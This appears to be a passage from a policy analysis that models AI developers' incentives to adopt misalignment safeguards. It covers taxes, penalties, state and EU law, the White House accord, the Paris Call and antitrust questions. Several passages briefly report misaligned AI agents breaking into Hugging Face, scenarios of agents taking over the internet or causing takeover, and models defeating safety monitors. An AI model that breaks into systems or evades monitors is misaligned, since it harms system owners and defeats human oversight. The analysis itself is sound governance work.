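If deployment costs $10 billion in the same example, this share is 49 percent. A smaller share can still lower the threshold. If the developer in the running example would receive 40 percent of the prize after losing its lead and 60 percent otherwise, the lead would be worth $100 billion instead of $500 billion. The race cost would fall to $2 billion and the threshold to 8.8 percent, provided the developer still had $500 billion to lose in a catastrophe.

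Tan suggests a treaty known as a windfall clause, under which the winner hands over part of its gains afterwards. This would be hardest to enforce where it matters most, because the winner in Tan's model gains economic and military dominance over its rival, which would then have no way to make it pay. Companies competing for ordinary profits in one country could sign an enforceable contract, but they would have to agree on which profits to share. Exchanging shares with one another before the race ended would be harder to undo.

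### Risk taxes and safety subsidies

A risk tax would charge the developer for the expected harm that it doesn't count. At a credence of 1 percent, the tax would be $9.5 billion without the safeguard (1 percent × 10 percent × $9.5 trillion) and $4.75 billion with it. Adopting the safeguard would save the developer $4.75 billion in tax and $0.25 billion in its own expected losses, a total of $5 billion, which is less than the safeguard's $10.2 billion cost. The developer would adopt it only at a credence above 2.04 percent, the same threshold as if it could pay for the full loss.

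A tax has an advantage over punitive damages because every developer pays it in advance, whether or not its model turns out to be misaligned. Punitive damages have to recover the same expected amount from only the developers whose models are misaligned, so each bill is much larger and more likely to bankrupt the developer. Even at a credence of 5 percent, the tax would be $47.5 billion, which the developer could pay.

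But the tax will be set correctly only if the government's probability estimate is accurate. A regulator that put the probability at 0.1 percent when it should have been 1 percent would charge a tenth of the correct amount. Developers would also have a reason to hide worrying evidence. The tax must also fall when a developer adopts the safeguard. A flat tax on revenue could discourage AI development in general but would leave the threshold at 41 percent, because the developer would owe the same with or without the safeguard.

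A subsidy lowers the safeguard's cost instead. Trout cites several proposals to reward AI safety with tax incentives. Paying the entire $0.2 billion running cost in the example would reduce the threshold only from 41 to 40 percent, because the race cost would remain. The government would have to pay about $10.1 billion to persuade the developer to adopt the safeguard at society's threshold. Most of this would compensate the developer for business it expects to lose to rivals. If every rival also had to adopt the safeguard, about $0.09 billion would be enough.

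A subsidy that makes safety research more productive may also lose part of its benefit because developers respond by moving faster, as they do in Gan's model.

Governments could also change the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing improves safety only if performance responds more strongly than safety to extra resources. If safety responds more strongly, the higher price makes a disaster more likely.

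They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A smaller subsidy usually helps if it goes to a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often increases the danger if it goes to one that is only slightly more concerned.

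## Safeguards required of every developer by law

A law that requires every competing developer to adopt a safeguard removes the race cost, because none of them falls behind by obeying. In the running example, this lowers the developer's threshold from 41 to 0.8 percent.

But the law makes cheating attractive, because a developer that secretly skips the safeguard can pull ahead while its rivals slow down to adopt it. Suppose this advantage is worth $10 billion, as much as the developer would have lost if it had been the only one to adopt the safeguard.

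### How large the penalty has to be

At a credence of 5 percent, the developer's calculation has four steps:

1. Skipping the safeguard saves $0.2 billion in running costs and brings an advantage worth $10 billion, a total of $10.2 billion.
2. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, which costs the developer 5 percent × 5 percent × $500 billion, or $1.25 billion.
3. The net gain from cheating is therefore $8.95 billion.
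4. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching the developer, half the penalty must exceed $8.95 billion. The penalty must be more than **$17.9 billion**.

The penalty has to exceed the net gain divided by the chance of detection. That means more than $89.5 billion if the chance is 10 percent, and more than $8.95 billion even if detection is certain. The penalty also has to be slightly larger when misalignment seems less likely, because the developer then expects a smaller loss from its own model. At a 1 percent credence in misalignment and a 50 percent chance of detection, the threshold is $19.9 billion. The developer could pay any of these penalties, but not the damages from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

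A regulator that inspects models before release can instead block any model that lacks the safeguard. The developer then still has to adopt the safeguard, but later than its rivals. If falling behind costs it $10 billion, a developer with a 50 percent chance of detection is as likely to lose $10 billion by cheating as to gain $8.95 billion, so it does better by complying. Blocking would be enough to deter cheating without a fine as long as the chance of detection was above 47 percent.

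### State and European law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

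Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, which doesn't have to include any particular safeguard. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer in the running example could promise to adopt the safeguard only at credences above 41 percent and still comply. The law requires developers to keep their promises, but it doesn't remove the race cost, because a rival can promise less.

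New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act gives the state's financial regulator broad authority to make rules, so its requirements may become more specific. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws of this type.

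The EU AI Act places extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). These developers must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, although they can choose most of the safeguards themselves.

| Law | In force | Main requirement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
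| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

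These fines are far too small to deter the developer in the running example. California would have to prove 17,900 separate violations for its fines to total $17.9 billion. Both states reduced their penalties while revising the laws. An analysis by California Assembly staff shows that an earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum used to be $30 million, which was still about 600 times too small to deter the developer.

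A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, which wouldn't be enough to deter noncompliance even if detection were certain. The European Commission's power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent.

A developer caught breaking its own framework might also lose customers' trust. If the lost trust cost it $5 billion, a 50 percent chance of detection would add $2.5 billion to the expected cost of cheating, still much less than the $8.95 billion gain.

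The state laws may do more to catch developers who cheat than to punish them. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. If these measures raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, the penalty needed would fall from $89.5 billion to $17.9 billion.

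### De facto licensing by the US government

The US government has already kept models off the market, although no statute sets out when it should do so. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review process for the most capable models and said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes two interventions that followed. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July.

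Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the government lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30. The government may use them again. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a senior member of the White House's AI task force has said the government would probably impose such controls on a company that did not "cooperate".

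The administration finished its review framework in August but didn't publish it. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the criteria for deciding which models it covers. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework should cover as an unanswered question.

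A blocked release would hurt a developer much more than a $1 million fine. But without a published standard, the developer can't tell which safeguards would prevent a block or whether its rivals have to adopt the same ones. If it adopts a costly safeguard and they don't, it still loses ground in the race. The review also grew out of concern about Mythos's hacking abilities, and a model with modest hacking abilities could still be misaligned.

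### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give federal review a basis in law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three had become law.

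| Proposal | Stage | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July 2026 bill | Independent organizations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

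The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in the running example. Its tests before internal use matter because a misaligned model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Such a limit would prevent developers from responding to compulsory safety spending by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model.

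Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is how long most of its measures would take to start. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

Any of these systems would also need enough skilled evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar federal proposal that relies on CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Review before release is effective only if the center can keep up with the releases. If it could properly examine only three in ten models, the chance of detection in the running example would be at most 30 percent, below the 47 percent needed for blocking to work without a fine. The institute suggests that government staff could test models faster and more independently than a new private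 industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from 2027 and may win some Republican support, but that Trump has resisted measures that could hold back the industry. The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican who co-led it, has not formally joined the revised version.

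### A weak standard that lowers safety

A legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe, depending on which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use, such as health care. The developer invests in safety and performance first, and the specialist then adds to both. Customers pay more for a product that is safer or performs better, and the two companies share the revenue.

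In a simple example with an equal split, each firm voluntarily contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5. If the law then forbids the specialist to sell a product with less than 0.4, the product already meets the standard, but the developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. The developer's share of the revenue from safety is then 0.2, with no costs to subtract, compared with 0.1875 after costs before the law. Safety therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the model, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 similarly reduces safety.

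Stricter rules that cover both firms can help everyone. If the developer must contribute at least 0.5 to safety and the finished product must reach a total of 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Without such rules, both firms would like to invest more, but neither can trust the other to invest more too.

The model has no competing developers, and the problem does not arise when the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer. The problem also arises only if customers will pay for safety. If they would pay nothing for protection against a catastrophe, neither firm would invest in it voluntarily, so a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to reduce. The result is therefore a better argument against regulating only the businesses that adapt AI models than against rules like SB 53, which apply to the models' developers.

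### A compulsory delay that moves the race

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period can also backfire. In Qi's model, two firms each decide when to release an AI system that becomes better and safer the longer they work on it. In the main example, the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Without regulation, both release at time 0.38 (the units are arbitrary), although the best time for society is 2.64. A minimum quality standard can make them wait that long. A tax equal to the harm delays release only until 0.78, because each firm still wants to be first.

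The waiting period begins when a firm announces that its system is finished, and the firm can't improve it after that. According to Qi, the firms therefore race to announce. With a wait of 0.19, they would finish at 0.19 and still release at 0.38. The system would get only half as much development time, and Qi's formulas imply that it would do 46 percent more harm.

Qi says this happens only if the firm can't improve its system while it waits, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from the announcement instead of the release. If the firm can keep working during the wait, the delay makes the system safer.

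However, even these conditions don't produce the result under Qi's own profit formula. A wait that applies to both firms reduces the profits from going first and going second by the same proportion, so neither firm gains a new reason to hurry. They should still finish at 0.38 and then release the same system at 0.57.

Qi's concern is more plausible if a rival outside the law will release at 0.38 anyway, because regulated firms would then have to finish earlier to keep up. A regulator could reduce this danger by letting developers fix problems during the wait, or by requiring a level of safety instead of a fixed delay. The safeguard in the running example already includes monitoring and tests that can lead to fixes.

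### Compliance without safety

A developer that wants to reduce risk will choose the safeguards that remove the most danger for their cost. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) argues that a developer under outside pressure will instead choose whatever satisfies the people applying it. Legislators must choose safeguards in advance, favor ones that inspectors can check, and deal with companies lobbying to change the details. Outside risk assessors concentrate on points they can justify to their audience. The resulting measures may do little about misalignment.

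Suppose the developer in the running example meets the legal requirement with a monitor that looks good in an inspection but reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points instead of 5. If the monitor still costs $2.2 billion, society's threshold rises from 0.44 to 4.4 percent. At a credence of 1 percent, the law would make society spend $2.2 billion to prevent $0.5 billion of expected damage.

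In principle, a limit on total risk would avoid this problem, because each developer could meet it in the cheapest effective way. Shlegeris doubts this would work. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would take much more drastic action. If a company's risk assessment showed that it met a limit acceptable to regulators, he would suspect the assessment was wrong.

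Shlegeris suggests two responses. One is to increase companies' motivation to reduce risk, or at least to appear to, and then steer it toward useful measures. The other is to campaign for particular safeguards, chosen partly because they are easy to explain and verify. He favors AI control, techniques meant to stop a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, because outsiders can evaluate these techniques more reliably than alignment. A commenter on the post points out that models with better hacking skills might defeat the monitors. A law that named particular techniques would therefore need frequent updates.

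Society can also tolerate some loss of effectiveness. At a credence of 5 percent, the safeguard in the running example is worth $2.2 billion to society if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.44 percentage points, less than a tenth of the original effect. Evaluators could test the safeguard's effectiveness by trying to defeat it, instead of only confirming that the developer had installed it. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be well placed to do this because they would work inside the companies.

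The law removes the competitive disadvantage of adopting a safeguard only if it requires that safeguard. If the most effective safeguard is hard to verify and the law leaves it out, a developer that adopts it voluntarily can still fall behind rivals.

### Rivals abroad

A national law may also leave foreign rivals free to race. If they account for a quarter of the race cost in the running example, or $2.5 billion, the developer's threshold under the law would be 11 percent instead of 0.8 percent, giving it a stronger reason to oppose the law. Society's threshold would change much less. The developer would have a 0.5 percent chance of losing its lead to a foreign rival. Even if a catastrophe were 1 percentage point more likely with that rival in the lead, the replacement risk would add only $0.5 billion to the safeguard's $2.2 billion cost, raising society's threshold from 0.44 to 0.54 percent.

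A national government may have a higher threshold than society as a whole because it counts business lost to foreign companies as a cost and may ignore damage abroad. If it counted the $2.5 billion and only a quarter of the $10 trillion in damage, its threshold would be 3.8 percent.

Concern about foreign competition has already affected US policy. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew an earlier version of the June order after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The final version cut the period for government access from 90 days to 30, according to Lawfare.

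A country can apply its law to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. This protects domestic developers from less careful foreign rivals only in the home market. Qi notes that companies may release models earlier in countries without such rules. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Nolan's sources say the US framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

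Qi reports that since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment. This requirement would remove the race cost of a safeguard against misalignment only if the assessment required something equally costly.

### Protection for established companies

Critics also argue that safety rules protect the largest developers from competition. A safeguard that costs $0.2 billion is a small expense for a company worth $500 billion but could be ruinous for a startup. Kristian Stout warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics) that federal review based on classified tests could favor established companies and slow innovation.

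This criticism has some force because, as Nolan reports, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the government's framework. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although others think the exclusion of open-weight models will help companies trying to catch up. The Center for American Progress raises the more serious possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

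The criticism applies less to the state laws because they place lighter duties on developers with revenue of $500 million or less. But a small company could build a dangerous model, and SB 53 says that further legislation may be needed for this reason. A rule based on a model's abilities would cover such a company, and a subsidy could help it pay for the safeguard.

Fewer competitors might even make AI safer. In Qi's model, adding a third firm moves the release date earlier, from 0.38 to about 0.17, because coming second is worth less when the firms that don't come first have to share the rest of the market. However, the model assumes that the first firm always keeps 70 percent of the market, and it doesn't account for the higher prices a few dominant companies might charge or the political influence they might have.

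Legislators can reduce the risk of favoritism without exempting any developer. The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress require the government to disclose any decision to restrict a model and give companies the right to challenge it in court. Published safety standards would also let smaller developers see what they must do and whether the government is holding their larger rivals to the same rules.

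## Agreements among developers

Without a regulator, developers could agree to adopt the same safeguard. Such an agreement works only if each developer prefers joint restraint to racing, can detect a breach in time, and can respond to it.

### Why agreements break down

Suppose the developer in the running example has one rival with an identical model, and both companies put the chance of misalignment at 5 percent. A catastrophe caused by either company would cost the developer $500 billion, so the developer's expected losses fall by $1.25 billion for each model that has the safeguard. A company that adopts the safeguard alone loses $10 billion to the other. The table shows the developer's gain or loss compared with neither company adopting.

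| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopts** | +$2.3 billion | −$8.95 billion |
| **Developer skips** | +$11.25 billion | $0 |

At any credence above 0.4 percent, both companies prefer joint adoption of the safeguard to racing. But the developer is $8.95 billion better off skipping it whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so without an enforceable agreement both skip it.

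*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI developers easier. Each corresponds to something in this example.

| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | The developer's estimate of the chance that its rival adopts |
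| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | $2.3 billion each |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | A loss of $8.95 billion, so exposure is high |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | A gain of $11.25 billion, so the advantage is high |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if neither cooperates | An expected loss of $5 billion each from the two models |

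A developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by cheating, so trust wouldn't be enough to sustain an agreement. The agreement has to make cheating less profitable, which it can do if the rival notices quickly and stops cooperating.

Suppose the safeguard takes three months and the $10 billion advantage builds up evenly over that time. If the rival discovers the breach, it drops the safeguard too, so the cheater's advantage stops growing and neither model becomes safer. Cheating then pays only if it goes undiscovered long enough to gain more than the $2.3 billion from joint adoption, which takes 23 percent of the three months, or about three weeks. At a credence of 1 percent, joint adoption is worth only $0.3 billion to each company, and the rival would have to discover the breach within three days to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that firms able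 to hide new capabilities can sustain restraint at intermediate levels of risk only if the delay before discovery is short.

The threat to stop cooperating is believable because continuing alone would cost the rival $8.95 billion. But carrying out the threat would leave both models without the safeguard. A contractual financial penalty would be safer, provided a court would enforce it.

### Commitments that depend on others

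A developer can avoid the risk of acting alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only once enough rivals have made the same promise. Suppose the developer has four rivals, each responsible for a quarter of its $10 billion race cost. The table shows the lowest credence at which the developer would want the commitment to take effect.

| Rivals that join | Remaining race cost | Threshold, counting only the danger from its own model | Threshold, also counting the danger from the models of rivals that join |
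|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| 1 | $7.5 billion | 31 percent | 15 percent |
| 2 | $5 billion | 21 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 3 | $2.5 billion | 11 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 4 | $0 | 0.8 percent | 0.16 percent |

The last column assumes all the models are equally dangerous and the developer would lose $500 billion in a catastrophe caused by any of them. At a credence of 5 percent, this developer should commit on condition that at least three rivals join, and it would pay nothing if fewer did.

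It is hard to choose how many companies must sign before an agreement takes effect. Suppose there are five developers. If each is bound once three rivals sign, four can form the agreement while the fifth stays out, benefits from their caution and pulls ahead. If all five must sign, staying out cancels the agreement, so each has a reason to join, but a single company that doubts the danger can block the rest. The commitment should also lapse if a breach leaves too few companies taking part. Otherwise, a signatory could cheat without losing the others' cooperation.

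Anthropic has made a one-sided version of this commitment. It has promised to match its rivals' safeguards if all of them are careful, without requiring them to promise anything in return. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers reduces risk about a quarter as much as binding all three would, so even a one-sided commitment can be useful.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

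He doesn't propose stopping development. He wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he would use the time for, including alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His plan has three steps:

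1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

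Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did and asked governments to require the same of them. It left limits on speed to the second step, which Amodei said would need government support for legal reasons. In the running example, Anthropic therefore promised to let others see what it was doing, but the speed limits that would remove the race cost depended on everyone else.

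OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to accept independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports. These responses made a later agreement more likely, but none of the three named a speed his company would keep to.

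Some critics suspected that the proposal would protect the companies making it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a range of reactions, from dismissing the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut to demanding a complete stop. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

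Anthropic has since brought in evaluators, but there is less evidence that it has slowed down. In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR's investigation had begun before the essay, so it is a poor test of whether Anthropic changed course afterwards. The company's six-week training delay came later that month and was much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would be valuable.

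In November Amodei also proposed a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would make the second step of his plan a common rule. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first.

### The White House accord

Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

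Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
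4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the internal and external reports.

The first layer covers misalignment directly, and the other three make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. But the accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

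The accord does little about the race cost. A signatory that adopts an expensive monitor can still lose customers to another whose cheap monitor meets the same description, and no signatory has promised to slow down. The accord might slightly increase the counted share, because American courts can treat an industry's usual precautions as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that ignored the four layers could have more trouble defending itself against a negligence claim.

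The auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals learn little unless the company publishes the results. In the example with one rival, this arrangement wouldn't reveal a breach within three weeks.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a supporter.

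According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. xAI did not sign either, so Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both it and the White House accord.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut the models down. The evaluations will cover both misuse and loss of control, and the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. They will also improve early warnings about serious incidents. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale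 harm, including cross-border harm.

The promise about liability is the only one in either document that addresses the counted share. If it led to laws that made victims more likely to recover damages, a developer would count more of the loss, up to what it could pay. The public repository and the warnings would give rivals more information than the accord does. They could also raise a developer's credence in misalignment if they showed that another company's similar model had behaved badly.

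No signatory promised to slow down, and several close rivals made no promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's statement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without follow-up from regulators.

| Measure | Race cost | Counted share | What rivals can observe |
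|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators | No direct effect | No direct effect | Published findings on safety practices and incidents |
| Amodei's second step, limits on speed | Would fall if every close rival took part | No direct effect | Depends on the evaluators |
| White House accord | Little effect | Possibly a slight increase through negligence law | Little, unless companies publish their audits |
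| Paris Call | Little effect | Could increase if governments strengthen liability | Standardized test results and warnings of serious incidents |

### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown would reduce the race cost more than any other part of Amodei's plan, but it is also the part most likely to be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could view a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risks of joint research, offers only partial protection.

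AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers sued the four companies within ten days of Amodei's essay, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If a court treated the $2 billion that users lose in the running example as damages, the developer would owe $6 billion. A 10 percent chance of that outcome would add $0.6 billion to the expected cost of the safeguard. Under an agreement that included every rival, this would raise the developer's threshold from 0.8 to 3.2 percent.

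The law protects users from agreements that benefit developers at users' expense. In the example with four rivals, all five developers would want an agreement among them to take effect at any credence in misalignment above 0.16 percent. This is well below society's threshold because the developers ignore what users lose. If a slowdown also let each developer cut research spending by $1 billion, they would profit from it even when certain that their models were aligned. Outsiders might struggle to tell such an agreement from a sincere one.

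Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

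Other current and former officials doubt that an exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share technical information about cyberattacks.

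But talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing to slow down. According to the Mondaq article, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In the running example, developers could probably share what they learned from monitoring and testing, but agreeing on the delay would be much riskier. The article also advises companies to keep making decisions independently. That is legally safe, but it makes it difficult to bind anyone to a slower pace.

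The companies have several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- They could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. This would not stop private lawsuits.
- The department is reportedly considering new guidance, which could explain what kinds of safety cooperation it accepts but would not change the law.
- Congress could pass a narrow exemption. To prevent abuse, it could require a government agency to approve each delay and consider what users would lose.
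- Companies can lobby together for a law that requires the safeguard, since antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government jointly.

In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors the still-open question of whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

### Checking from the inside

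An agreement on development speed needs someone who can see unreleased models, since a developer could appear to comply while secretly moving faster. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly criticize those redactions without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

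METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, though separate from the embedded team's work, is a useful test of what outsiders can measure. METR interviewed researchers and used sensitive internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such a measurement could detect a developer that had doubled its speed, but probably not one that was 20 percent over an agreed limit. The investigation also took months, while a cheater in the example with one rival needs only three weeks.

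Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster. This is a serious problem for an agreement among developers, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it advance its own research.

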